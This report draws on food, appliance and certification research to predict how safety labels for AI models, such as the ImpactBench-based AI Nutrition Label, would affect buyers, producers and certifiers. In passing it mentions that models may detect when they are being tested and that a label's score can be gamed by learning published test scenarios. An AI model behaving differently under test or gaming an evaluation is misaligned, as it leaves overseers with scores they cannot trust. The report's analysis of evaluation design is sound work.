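# What product labelling research predicts about safety labels for AI models

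## What safety labels for AI models are and who would use them

A safety label is a short, standard statement about a product's safety, written for people who are choosing or using the product. Packaged food, cars, household appliances and restaurants have carried labels for decades, and researchers have measured how those labels affected buyers, producers and the bodies that award them. AI models, the large trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, have only begun to get labels. Predictions about what a label would do for AI safety therefore have to rely on research into labels for older products.

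In this report, "buyer" means whoever chooses the model, whether a person, a firm, a public body or a developer who builds on it. "Producer" means the firm that makes the labelled product, which is usually the AI company.

### Five forms of label

Most labels take one of five forms:

- A warning label is a mark that a product must carry when it passes a set limit. Chile puts black octagons on packaged food that is high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories. Food below the limits carries no mark at all.
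- A graded label places each product on a scale. Nutri-Score, which France introduced in 2017, gives foods a letter from A to E.
- A seal is a pass-or-fail mark for products that meet a standard, like the UL mark on a lamp or a toaster. The buyer never learns by how much the toaster passed.
- A facts panel lists measured amounts in a fixed layout. The Nutrition Facts box on American food is the usual example.
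- A long report sets out tests, risks and instructions in full. The leaflet folded into a box of prescription medicine is one that many people own and few have read to the end.

A letter grade is an interpretive label because it shows whether a value is good or bad, while a facts panel gives only the value and leaves the reader to judge it. Some labels do both. *Efficacy of front-of-package nutrient labels designed for mandatory implementation in the USA* (Lemmon, Grummon and colleagues, 2026) studied a label that the US Food and Drug Administration proposed in 2025. The label prints "low", "medium" or "high" next to the percentage of a recommended daily amount.

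People who work on food labels disagree about which form is best, and the answer depends partly on what the label is for. GHAI's *Summary Score Evidence Sheet* (2026), from an advocacy group that favours warnings, rates them above scores like Nutri-Score for helping shoppers quickly spot products high in nutrients of concern, which is what warnings are designed to do. But if two cereals both fall below the limit, neither carries a warning, and a letter score may help a shopper choose between them. IFIC's *Americans' Perceptions of Nutrition Labels* (2026), a survey with food-industry funding, describes the Nutrition Facts box as still among the most recognizable sources of nutrition information after more than 30 years, but that is weak evidence that the box works, because people can recognize a label without acting on it.

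A system card is at the long end of this range. It is the report an AI company publishes with a model, covering the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The older and usually shorter form is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. Anthropic published a system card in 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI published one for its October 2026 update of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Strictly speaking, a system card is not a safety label, since it is neither short nor standard, and buyers cannot easily compare two companies' cards. But it can include awkward qualifications that a letter grade cannot, such as evidence that a model can tell when someone is testing it.

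A mark showing that a picture, video or text came from an AI system is different from a safety label, because it describes the origin of that content rather than how safe the model is.

### One AI label up close

The AI Nutrition Label, which the MIT Media Lab and several partner universities launched in October 2026, is a graded label despite its name. It summarizes a larger test, ImpactBench, which Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. It covers how a model treats the person using it and mostly leaves out harm to anyone else, such as the victim of a hacking agent.

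Each metric is a single behaviour that a conversation either contains or does not. The team collected behaviours from 26 benchmarks (standard sets of tests), some existing and some newly submitted by outside experts. Claude Opus 5 drafted the metrics in a common format and researchers revised them, producing 809 in total. Of these, 460 are positive, meaning a model passes by doing something helpful, such as asking a student to reason through a problem. The other 349 are negative, meaning a model passes by avoiding something harmful, such as excessive flattery.

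Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote three situations for each metric, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 then played the user for up to six turns, with hidden instructions to push the tested model into failing. For example, a simulated student might mention a close deadline and demand the finished essay. GPT-5.6 Luna read each completed conversation and marked whether the behaviour was present. Each of the ten tested models had six conversations for each of the 809 metrics, making 48,540 conversations in total.

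A model's score is the share of its conversations that passed, and the label shows that score as a school grade. The table shows the paper's sample comparison.

| Category | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall impact | B- (0.71) | C+ (0.69) |
| Avoids factual hallucination | A- | A- |
| Avoids sexual and intimate behaviour | B | A |
| Avoids sycophancy | B- | B |
| Avoids toxicity | B+ | C |
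| Avoids harmful bias and discrimination | B- | B |
| Avoids unsafe advice | B | C+ |
| Avoids financial and legal harm | B- | C |
| Promotes agency | D- | D- |
| Promotes learning and skill development | F | D- |

The paper does not give the cut-offs between letters, though one of them evidently falls between 0.69 and 0.71. Both overall figures match the share of all conversations that the model passed, with positive and negative metrics pooled. Pooling gives the most weight to the benchmarks with the most metrics, and two of the 26 benchmarks supply about a third of all metrics. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues recalculated the results with every benchmark counting equally, Luna passed 72.3% on positive metrics and 58.5% on negative ones, while Sonnet passed 71.5% and 59.3%. The average of the two rates is 65.4% for both models. The difference between C+ and B- therefore comes from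 the weighting. A parent who counted rows in the table would find Sonnet ahead in four categories and Luna in three.

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* says that the project names no single best model and imposes no single weighting. An overall grade at the top of the label fits poorly with that guidance. The separate rows are more informative, especially the ones about harm. Across the ten models, the gap in pass rates between best and worst was 15.9 percentage points on positive metrics and 38.6 on negative metrics. Averages also hide particular strengths. GLM-5.2 ranked ninth on positive metrics overall but first on a benchmark of creative support.

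When the judge graded the same conversations three times, it gave the same verdict each time on 82.5% of them. The majority view of a panel of 19 outside experts matched the judge's verdict in 83.3% of the cases reviewed. The experts agreed less with one another, and pairs of them gave the same verdict only 44.4% of the time on whether a model had properly supported a learner's reasoning. Part of the uncertainty therefore lies in the behaviours themselves, and a better judge would not remove it. Opus, Sonnet and Luna helped build or run the test and are also among the ten models it grades. A judge might favour its own conversations, and none of the published reliability figures measures this separately.

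Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the label. It measures a model's behaviour, so a pass on supporting independence does not show that the model has made anyone more independent. The conversations are stress tests, so the failure rates do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Six turns are too few to capture dependence that builds over months. The models may also have detected that they were being tested. All ten models scored zero on avoiding one kind of intrusion into users' planning, and the researchers want to audit the scoring before attributing that result to the models.

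### Other labels in use or on the table

Some companies publish facts panels about their own AI products. Twilio, which sells communications software, introduced "AI Nutrition Facts" in 2023, listing details such as the underlying model and whether it was trained on customer data. The largest AI companies already routinely publish system cards. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a US state designates to assess AI systems or models, and its verdict would be closer to a seal than these disclosures are.

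Pressure for outside checks also comes from within the industry. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for an AI standards body in July 2026, as Deutscher reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). By August he was pressing for independent oversight of the most powerful models, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026). At a summit in Dublin on 14 October, he described the year's hacking incidents involving AI agents as "early warning shots" and said bigger ones could come within a year or two if security did not catch up, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). Standards and oversight fall short of a label, but a certifier, a body that judges products and awards or refuses the label, would need them before its label meant much.

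### Who would read them

The AI Nutrition Label is intended first for the general public. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) gives the examples of a parent choosing a homework helper and a teacher comparing how well two models support learning. But the test behind the label fits these readers least well. The researchers tested the models through their APIs, the interfaces that programmers use, whereas a family uses a finished app with its own instructions, memory and safeguards. The test also did not cover the special modes for learning or for children that some apps have, which the parent would want to know about.

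Developers are in a better position because they buy the API. They choose a model, add their own instructions and can run further tests before release. A company that buys AI for its staff has bargaining power that ordinary consumers lack, so it can demand documents and ask a supplier to explain a bad result. Such a buyer may use a grade only to shorten its list of candidates and consult the system card later.

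To price a policy, an insurer has to estimate how often a model will cause a loss and how large the loss will be. ImpactBench's failure rates do not provide either number. An insurer might still find a seal useful as a condition of cover.

Regulators and journalists will mostly want to see the evidence behind the grade. ImpactBench lets anyone go from a letter grade to the metrics, the scenarios and the full transcripts. On the project's site, the MIT Media Lab quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, who welcomes the label as a shared tool for regulators and citizens, though I would not assume one design can serve both.

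### Three routes from a label to a safer model

A label can matter by changing what buyers choose, so that the safer producer gains customers. For this to happen, buyers need to see the label, understand it, care about what it shows and have a safer model to switch to. Randomized trials are good at testing the early steps, since researchers can show a label to one group and withhold it from another. The things to check in each trial are whether people who saw the label chose differently, and whether they were making a real choice or just answering a survey.

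Producers may also change the product, which is called reformulation. This can happen even if few buyers look at the label, because the producer will still see it. The main evidence comes from studies of labelling laws, which have to separate improvements due to changed products from those due to changes in what people buy.

The risk with this route is gaming, which means raising the labelled score without a matching improvement in the quality it is meant to measure. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, for example, suggest that developers feed a model's ImpactBench failures on learning, autonomy and dependence back into training. The grade would rise whether the model then treated real students better, which is reformulation, or had only learned to recognize the published scenarios, which is gaming. Checks of labelled products can distinguish the two by comparing the label with a new measurement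 made by someone else under different conditions.

Certifiers are supposed to make producers earn the label and give buyers a reason to believe it. That works only as long as the certifier's verdicts are sound. Studies and histories of certifiers address whether verdicts depend on who pays, and whether standards loosen over the years while the mark stays the same. Economic theory applies to all three routes and addresses when a producer would volunteer an unflattering label.

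Funding can raise questions about the independence of university projects too. The MIT Media Lab calls ImpactBench independent because researchers evaluate the models, rather than the companies that build them. The project also lists Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, as a supporter, and two of the ten models are Google's. Those two ranked sixth and eighth on positive metrics, which doesn't suggest favouritism, but a buyer who sees only the letter grade can't check for it.

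## What economic theory says labels do

Economists have worked out the conditions under which a label should change what producers do. Four simple models cover most of the labels described above. The examples use invented numbers, and "quality" can stand for a safety score from 0 to 100.

### When producers publish results unasked

In a simple model market, every producer knows the quality of its own product, but buyers know only that quality scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Buyers pay one dollar for each point of quality they expect. A producer may publish its score or stay silent, but it can't lie.

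Suppose buyers first offer $50, the average value, for any product without a published score. Sellers with scores above 50 then earn more by publishing them. The remaining unpublished scores run from 0 to 50, so buyers cut their offer to $25, and sellers with scores above 25 publish too. The offer then falls to $12.50, and so on. After seven rounds, only sellers with scores below 1 have not published. Economists call this process unravelling.

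Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that the same thing happens with a single seller and no rounds. His example is a seller labelling a box of apples. If the label says "at least six apples", a buyer can conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. If the box has no label, the buyer can conclude that it is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not invent them. If AI companies and their buyers behaved like this, each company would publish its safety results and buyers would assume that any company that didn't had bad ones, so a law requiring safety labels would add nothing.

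*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind unravelling. One is that publishing is free. Suppose instead that it costs $10, perhaps for an outside audit, and that product values are spread evenly from $0 to $100. Producers whose products are worth less than some cut-off *t* stay silent. Buyers pay *t*/2 for a silent product, because that is the average value of silent products. A producer exactly at the cut-off earns the same whether or not it publishes, so *t* − 10 = *t*/2, and *t* = 20. A fifth of the market stays silent, even though buyers value the silent products correctly on average.

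Spending on disclosure may itself be wasteful. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concluded that businesses disclose more than is best for society and found no support for making disclosure mandatory. In the example, four-fifths of producers spend $10 each, and this only changes which producers earn more. But the example takes quality as fixed and ignores harm to anyone other than the buyer and seller, so it is a poor guide to AI safety, where labels are largely meant to change the product. Jovanovic also cautioned that his results seemed to depend on the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality.

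Buyers may also be too trusting. Let *n* be the share who assume a silent producer is average and pay $50, while the rest correctly pay *t*/2. If a silent producer earns the average of what all buyers pay, it gets 50*n* + (1 − *n*)*t*/2. A producer at the cut-off would earn *t* by publishing for free. These amounts are equal when *t* = 100*n*/(1 + *n*), so if half of buyers are trusting, every producer below 33 stays silent. If publishing costs *c*, the cut-off is *t* = (2*c* + 100*n*)/(1 + *n*).

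| Share of trusting buyers | Silent below, if publishing is free | Silent below, if publishing costs $10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 |
| 10% | 9 | 27 |
| 25% | 20 | 36 |
| 50% | 33 | 47 |
| All | 50 | 60 |

Some buyers do trust a silent seller too much, at least in the laboratory. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it otherwise. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A buyer who has never heard of a safety score also can't infer anything from its absence. The formula doesn't give the share of trusting buyers in a real market, and that share probably differs between corporate purchasing teams and parents choosing a homework helper.

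Producers don't always know their own scores either. Suppose a quarter of them have never tested their products and buyers can't tell which ones. A producer with a bad result can then withhold it and pass as untested. The cut-off is 33 again, this time with no trusting buyers and no cost of publishing. Half the products without a published score are then untested and average 50, and the other half have bad scores that average about 17, so buyers pay about $33 for a product without a published score.

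If a law forces companies to publish whatever they find, a company can avoid bad news by not looking for it. Dranove and Jin describe models with this result and give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects. A rule that also names the tests a company must run would be harder to avoid.

Milgrom's proof assumes that buyers know when a seller is withholding information. He also examined what happens when buyers can take in only a few facts. The seller then shows his best results, and buyers assume that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Suppose a model scores 90, 80, 70, 40 and 20 on five tests, and a buyer will read only two scores. The company shows the 90 and the 80. The buyer correctly concludes that the other three scores are 80 or lower, but can't tell whether they are 70, 40 and 20 or all 78. A label with fixed rows, like the AI Nutrition Label,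 prevents the company from choosing which results to show.

Some producers have a reason to hide even a good score. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when products have several attributes and buyers want different things, a firm may choose not to disclose its quality, whether high or low, even if disclosure is free. Dranove and Jin explain that this is because better-informed buyers can make rivals compete harder on price. Disclosure can also hurt a whole industry. Cigarette makers were reluctant to reveal long-term harm, even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others, because any comparison would have reminded smokers of the danger.

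When quality is too hard to verify, a warranty may partly substitute for a label. Suppose a buyer gains $100 from a product that works and $20 from one that fails, and the producer promises to pay the $80 difference. The buyer then gets $100 of value either way and doesn't need to know the failure rate. The promise costs a producer an average of $4 per sale if 5% of its products fail and $24 if 30% do, so a refusal to offer it suggests a high failure rate. Grossman was surprised that sellers didn't use warranties more often. But many of the worst harms from AI would fall on people other than the buyer, and a warranty to the buyer would not cover them.

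Grossman saw little need for disclosure laws where disclosure is free and a buyer can ask about the few things that matter. He made an exception for products like houses, which have so many possible defects that a buyer doesn't know what to ask. An AI model is more like a house in this respect. But he also warned that under very broad duties to disclose, a seller who fears lawsuits may publish so much that the disclosures no longer reveal quality. A very long system card could have the same problem.

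### What a pass mark rewards

A seal leaves the buyer to guess by how much a product passed. Milgrom remarks that when a salesman says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, a buyer might infer that it does not exceed the standard by much. The producer's costs are another reason to expect a narrow pass.

Suppose the limit is 60, passing is worth $12 to a producer, and each point of improvement costs $2. A producer will then pay for up to six points. One scoring 56 improves, because it spends $8 to gain $12. One scoring 50 doesn't, because it would have to spend $20. One scoring 75 gets the seal without improving. Producers that improve stop at 60, because another point would cost $2 and earn nothing.

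As a result, there are no products just below the limit and many at 60, a pattern economists call bunching. Chile's food law is a good place to look for it.

The limit's benefit depends heavily on how many products just miss it. If products are spread evenly from 0 to 100, only 6% of them improve, by three points on average, and the market average rises by 0.18 points. If they are spread evenly from 50 to 60, the same prize moves 60% of them and the market average rises by 1.8 points. For AI models, the best limit may not stay the best for long. Most models could just miss a limit this year and all of them pass it next year, and the seal would then give nobody a reason to improve.

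A graded label has several limits, so more producers have a next step within reach, but its effect depends on how much buyers value each step. Suppose the $12 prize becomes four prizes of $3, at 20, 40, 60 and 80. At $2 a point, a producer will now pay for at most 1.5 points of improvement to reach the next grade. If products range evenly from 0 to 100, 6% of them improve, as before, but by only 0.75 points on average, so the total gain is a quarter of that under the single limit. If each step were worth the full $12, 24% of products would improve and the total gain would be four times that under the single limit. An exact score would reward every point, but in this simple case no producer would improve unless buyers paid at least $2 for each one.

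The calculation also shows how gaming can crowd out reformulation. Suppose gaming the test costs only 50 cents a point. A producer will now pay for up to 24 points, and every producer within that range will game the test rather than reformulate. Far more products will carry the seal, but the added ones will be no safer than before. A test would avoid this problem if real improvement were the cheapest way to raise a score, but such a test is hard to design.

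A pass mark also affects the products that miss it. Once producers have responded to the limit of 60, the products without a seal range from 0 to 54 and average 27, so a product at 53 is grouped with products that are, on average, far worse. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show that certification can lower overall welfare for this kind of reason when it is costly, or when it is free but quite inaccurate. Certification lowers the average quality of uncertified goods, which may lead some high-quality producers to leave the market. A small AI developer with a fairly safe model and no money for certification would be in a similar position.

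The $12 and the $2 are both assumptions. The first figure depends on how many buyers notice the mark and switch because of it, which trials can measure at least in part. The second, the cost of a point of safety, is harder to find out because producers seldom publish it, but researchers can infer something about it from how much products change after a labelling law takes effect.

### Safety that the label leaves out

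A label covers only what someone can test. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. It begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

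In the central version of the model, the worker can move effort freely between tasks, and how burdensome the work is depends only on total effort. The worker does some work even without a bonus, as most teachers do. A bonus for one task then draws effort away from the others.

The same reasoning applies to a company with ten units of effort to divide between two kinds of safety, only one of which the label tests. Suppose the level of each kind equals the square root of the effort put into it, so each additional unit adds less than the one before. With five units on each, both levels are about 2.2 and total safety is about 4.5. If the label leads the company to put nine units into the tested kind and one into the other, the score buyers see rises by about a third, to 3, but the untested level falls to 1 and total safety falls to 4.

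The company spends nine units on tested safety and one on untested safety only if a point of tested safety earns three times as much as a point of untested safety. A smaller reward does much less damage. If a point of tested safety earned one and a half times as much, the company would spend about 6.9 units on tested safety and 3.1 on untested safety. The tested score would rise by 18%, and total safety would fall by only about 2%.

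A label might also lead the company to put more effort into safety overall. If the company keeps the nine-to-one split, total safety returns to its old level once total effort rises by a quarter, to 12.5 units. Any further increase makes the product safer than before, though unevenly.

The two kinds of work may also help each other. Suppose half of the effort spent on tested safety also counts towards untested safety. An even split now gives a total of about 5.0 and the nine-to-one split gives 5.3, so the label improves safety even with no extra effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same point about teaching. If work on basic skills makes higher-order skills easier to teach, the case for rewarding test scores gets stronger. Someone designing an AI label would therefore want experiments on whether, say, training a model to avoid giving bad advice also makes it less likely to help with hacking.

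But Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the best contract can include no bonus when the unmeasured part of the job is essential. Their example is a builder who remodels a house. The owner can check whether the work finishes on time but can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those, the best contract pays a fixed price and offers no bonus for punctuality. The AI Nutrition Label raises a similar concern. Its test mostly concerns the person using the model, so a large reward for a good grade could draw effort away from protecting everyone else.

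Their other remedies concern how to organize the work. An employer can forbid or limit competing activities, or give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An AI company could similarly give untested risks their own team and a budget that the label team can't spend. Regulators could also set minimum requirements for risks that the label omits, though they would need a way to check compliance.

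Shifting effort toward what a label tests is different from gaming the test, because the tested kind of safety improves. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who cheated by giving her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. A buyer looking only at scores could not tell cheating from a shift of effort. A test with new questions would reveal the cheating, but revealing a shift of effort requires testing something the label left out.

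### When certifiers have reasons to be lenient

In the first three models, the published result is accurate. In practice, it often comes from a certifier with its own financial interests.

Suppose buyers in the earlier market, where quality ranges from 0 to 100, pay nothing for an uncertified product, and a single certifier charges a flat fee. If it publishes exact scores, only producers whose scores exceed the fee will pay. Its most profitable fee is $50, which half the producers pay, so it earns an average of $25 per producer in the market. If it instead gave the same seal to everyone who paid, sealed products would be worth $50 on average, every producer would pay almost $50 for a seal, and the certifier would earn nearly twice as much. The seal would give buyers no information, even though the certifier never lied.

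The flat fee is part of the problem, because a certifier that could charge each producer according to its score would earn just as much by publishing exact scores. Competition between certifiers may also help. Dranove and Jin cite Lizzeri (1999) among the models in which ratings become more informative when certifiers compete on both their prices and their criteria. They add that several certifiers still don't give buyers full information unless competition is perfect.

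Competition among certifiers can also make labels less reliable, because producers can shop around. Suppose a bad product has a 20% chance of passing any one certifier's test. If its producer tries three certifiers whose errors are independent, the product has a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of failing all three tests, and so a 49% chance of passing at least one. The producer then publishes the pass and hides the failures. According to Dranove and Jin, Skreta and Veldkamp showed in 2009 that shopping and selective disclosure can bias published ratings even when every certifier's own estimates are unbiased.

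A pass is weaker evidence of quality when producers can try several certifiers and publish only a favourable result. Suppose half of all products are good, and each test passes 80% of good products and 20% of bad ones. If every producer tries one certifier, a product with a pass has an 80% chance of being good. If every producer tries up to three and publishes only a pass, that chance falls to 67%. Buyers who know that producers shop around can allow for this, but those who take the seal at face value will trust it too much.

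Certifiers often share methods and may make the same mistakes, so a producer may gain less by shopping among them. If all three certifiers would make the same error, a bad product's chance of being certified stays at 20%. For AI certifiers, the figure would probably lie between 20% and 49%, and finding it would require several of them to test the same models. A public register of every attempt, including failures, would address shopping more directly.

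How a certifier charges also affects who applies. Suppose a pass is worth $12. One attempt is then worth $2.40 on average to the producer of a bad product and $9.60 to the producer of a good one. A $5 fee, due whatever the result, would deter only the producer of the bad product. If the certifier charges only for a pass, that producer can keep trying at no risk. A company can also keep trying at no risk by running the certifier's test privately before applying, as long as private runs are cheap.

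A certifier may also deliberately inflate its verdicts. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro modelled this for credit ratings in a 2012 paper. Dranove and Jin, who cite an earlier version, report that inflation is more likely when more buyers take ratings at face value, or when the certifier expects inflation to do less damage to its reputation. Suppose an inflated grade is worth $40 to a producer if every buyer believes it, and proportionately less if only some do. Suppose also that the certifier expects to lose $15 of future business by inflating. If half of buyers believe the grade, the certifier can charge up to $20 for it and gains by inflating. If only a quarter believe it, the certifier can charge at most $10 and does better by grading honestly.

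Sceptical buyers therefore protect trusting ones to some extent. This matters for AI labels aimed at the general public, who are less likely than corporate buyers to question a grade. The economic model does not include estimates of the share of trusting buyers or the loss of reputation. Data on credit ratings give some evidence of how certifiers respond to who pays them.

A labeller that charged buyers instead of producers would have one less reason to please producers, but buyers have little reason to pay for information they can get free. Dranove and Jin give the example of diners who don't need to buy a restaurant guide because they can see a long queue outside a place it recommends. People choosing an AI model could likewise copy the choice of a well-informed company.

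Reputation is a limited safeguard against dishonest certification, partly because buyers may need years to tell an honest mistake from a deliberate one. A certifier can build trust with accurate verdicts and then exploit it. Dranove and Jin describe a model of rating agencies in which reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large share of its income comes from rating simple assets. By the same logic, a firm that also certifies simple products such as lamps and toasters would have more to lose from a scandal than one that certifies only AI models.

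## What trials show about buyers who see a label

The economic models have to assume how many buyers will notice a label and switch because of it. For ordinary goods, researchers have measured this in trials that randomly assign shops, diners or callers to groups, so a clear difference between large groups is very likely due to the label.

### Calorie labels

Researchers have tested calorie counts on menus and food packaging many times. *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies, 18 of them randomized trials, for Cochrane, an organization that publishes reviews of health evidence. The review included only studies with direct records of what people chose or ate, such as receipts. Its main estimate, from 16 randomized studies with 9,850 participants, is that people who saw calorie labels selected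 1.8% less energy, or about 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal. That is around two almonds, according to Cochrane's news item, *Calorie labelling leads to modest reductions in selection and consumption*.

Some of the studies recorded calories per meal and others calories per day. To combine them, Clarke and colleagues divided each study's difference by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's choices varied. The average difference was 0.06 standard deviations. To convert this to calories, they assumed a 600-calorie meal with a standard deviation of 185, based on a British diet survey, which gives a difference of about 11 calories (0.06 × 185). With a standard deviation of 300, the same finding would mean 18 calories.

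An effect of 0.06 is very small. If calorie choices follow a bell curve, a random diner who saw labels would choose a meal with fewer calories than a random diner who didn't just under 52% of the time, compared with 50% if labels had no effect. But the estimate is fairly precise, with a plausible range of 6 to 15 calories, and Clarke and colleagues rate the evidence as high-certainty.

The average doesn't show how many people reacted. If one diner in ten used the label and cut 110 calories, the average would also fall by 11 calories. Clarke and colleagues point to evidence that people often don't notice calorie labels and that only a small, motivated group may use them.

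Small reductions in food energy can still matter, because people eat every day. Clarke and colleagues cite an estimate that 24 extra calories a day, about 1.4% of intake, accounted for a weight gain of 9 kilograms over ten years among the English adults who gained most. People choosing an AI model have far fewer chances to act on a label, though each choice may cover months of use.

### Why other reviews found larger effects

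*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) found that food labels reduced energy intake by 6.6%, more than three times the Cochrane figure. They also reduced total fat intake by 10.6% and other unhealthy choices by 13%. Vegetable consumption rose by 13.5%, though only five studies measured it.

Part of the gap may come from comparing different outcomes. The 1.8% figure is for food selected, while Shangguan and colleagues mostly report food consumed. For food consumed, Clarke and colleagues estimate a 5.9% reduction, close to the 6.6% figure. But they have little confidence in their estimate because it comes from eight laboratory studies with short exposures.

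The reviews also had different standards for evidence. Shangguan and colleagues accepted non-randomized studies and people's own reports of what they ate. *Front and center* (2018), a Tufts University press release about the research, says that many of the studies were not randomized and that restaurant studies often covered a single meal. People who know that a study is about healthy eating may report eating less than they did. Shangguan and colleagues found no significant difference between stronger and weaker study designs, which is evidence against the idea that weaker designs inflated the effect. In the Cochrane review, however, the effect was 0.05 standard deviations in studies with a low risk of bias and 0.12 in the rest.

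The age of the studies probably matters too. Shangguan and colleagues searched for studies in 2014. The 2018 version of the Cochrane review also relied on older work and estimated a 7.8% reduction from three trials. Newly included studies carry about 95% of the weight in the current estimate, and many of them took place in working restaurants, cafeterias and shops. An earlier review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of restaurant menu calorie labeling* (Long, Tobias and colleagues, 2015), also suggested a small effect in such places. It found a reduction of about 8 calories across six controlled restaurant studies, which was not distinguishable from zero.

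Much larger estimates are still used for other kinds of label. In *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, Song and colleagues (2021) found that nutrient warnings multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 3.6 and traffic-light labels by 1.5. If half of shoppers would choose the healthier product without a label, those figures imply that 78% would choose it with a warning and 60% with traffic lights. Warnings may well work better than calorie counts. But Clarke and colleagues caution that other recent reviews, including Song's, typically draw on studies of hypothetical choices in artificial settings, which they excluded from their own review.

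The choice of estimate can greatly change a policy forecast. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity*, a modelling study for England, takes its figures from Song and colleagues and assumes that warnings would cut the energy people buy in packaged food by 12.9%. That is about seven times the Cochrane figure for calorie labels.

### From the laboratory to the supermarket

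In 2016 the French government asked researchers to test four nutrition labels in real shops to help it decide which to endorse. *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2020) reports the trial. The researchers randomly chose ten supermarkets for each label and 20 more as controls. Research assistants put 1.9 million stickers on 1,266 products, all fresh prepared foods, pastries, breads or canned meals. The trial lasted ten weeks. The researchers compared loyalty-card records for 171,827 shoppers from the fifth week onwards, when the novelty had worn off, with records from the same weeks a year earlier.

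Dubois and colleagues scored each shopper's basket on a British nutrition scale that runs from −15 for the best foods to +40 for the worst. They compared their results with a laboratory study of the same four labels by Crosetto and colleagues, in which people shopped from a paper catalogue of 290 products, first without labels and then with them. The table shows both sets of results and answers from a survey in some of the supermarkets. Negative numbers mean healthier baskets.

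| Label | Design | Shoppers who noticed labels | Ranked three foods correctly, before and with label | Basket change in laboratory | Basket change in supermarkets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | One grade, A to E | 48% | 56%, 89% | −2.65 | −0.142 |
| Nutri-Couleurs | Traffic-light colour for each nutrient | 31% | 61%, 28% | −1.40 | −0.115 |
| SENS | One of four coloured triangles | 46% | 65%, 79% | −0.81 | −0.062 |
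| Nutri-Repère | Single-colour bar for each nutrient | 37% | 61%, 21% | −1.02 | −0.024 |

On average, the laboratory effects were 17 times as large as the supermarket effects. Nutri-Score, the most effective label, improved the average basket by only 2.5%, and none of the four basket changes was statistically significant at the 5% level.

Dubois and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap. The laboratory participants knew that researchers were watching, and they had seen the same catalogue without labels minutes earlier, which made the labels hard to miss. Every product in the catalogue had a label, while in the supermarkets each manufacturer decided whether to take part. Supermarket shoppers also had weeks to return to old habits. Hypothetical answers can't explain the gap, because the laboratory participants had to buy a random selection of the products they chose.

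The laboratory results were a better guide to which label would do best than to how large its effect would be. Nutri-Score came first and Nutri-Couleurs second in both studies, although the other two labels swapped places. Laboratory experiments may therefore help a designer choose between labels even when they greatly overstate the labels' effects. An experiment that shows people two AI models side by side, each with a label, is more like the catalogue experiment than the supermarket trial.

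The survey suggests that Nutri-Score's effect was limited partly because many shoppers didn't notice it. Fewer than half had, even with signs and leaflets in the aisles. When interviewers pointed shoppers to the label and asked them to rank three foods, 89% got the order right, so most people could understand it once they looked. But how well people understood a label didn't reliably predict sales. Nutri-Couleurs seemed to confuse people in the ranking task, yet it came second in the purchase data.

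Nutri-Score's effect was clearest among the healthiest third of products in each category, where purchases rose by 14%. Dubois and colleagues found no effect on the least healthy third, but that estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a fall in purchases as large as the rise among the healthiest products.

The supermarket trial also provides a test of unravelling, the theory that buyers will assume the worst about a product if its maker doesn't disclose its quality. Manufacturers who declined to take part probably had less healthy products on average, but Dubois and colleagues found no significant fall in sales of products without stickers. Shoppers may not have known that labelling was voluntary. If AI labels are voluntary too, a company with a bad result may lose little by not publishing it, at least among ordinary consumers.

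Nutri-Score helped most with fresh prepared foods, where nutritional quality varied most, and had no visible benefit for breads, where it varied least. With only four categories, this pattern is suggestive at best, but it makes sense, because a label can't help people switch to a better product if the products are nearly the same. An AI label would likewise be more useful for behaviours on which models differ widely.

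### Labels that depend on a salesperson

Some buyers hear about a label only if a salesperson mentions it. Allcott and Sweeney (2014), in *The Role of Sales Agents in Information Disclosure*, studied this at an American retailer's call centre for water heaters, using the ENERGY STAR label for energy-efficient products. ENERGY STAR heaters cost about $645 and standard ones about $420, according to the research network J-PAL. Allcott and Sweeney calculated that the energy savings gave a typical household a return of 13% to 18% a year on the extra cost, but only about 3% of the heaters the retailer sold had the label.

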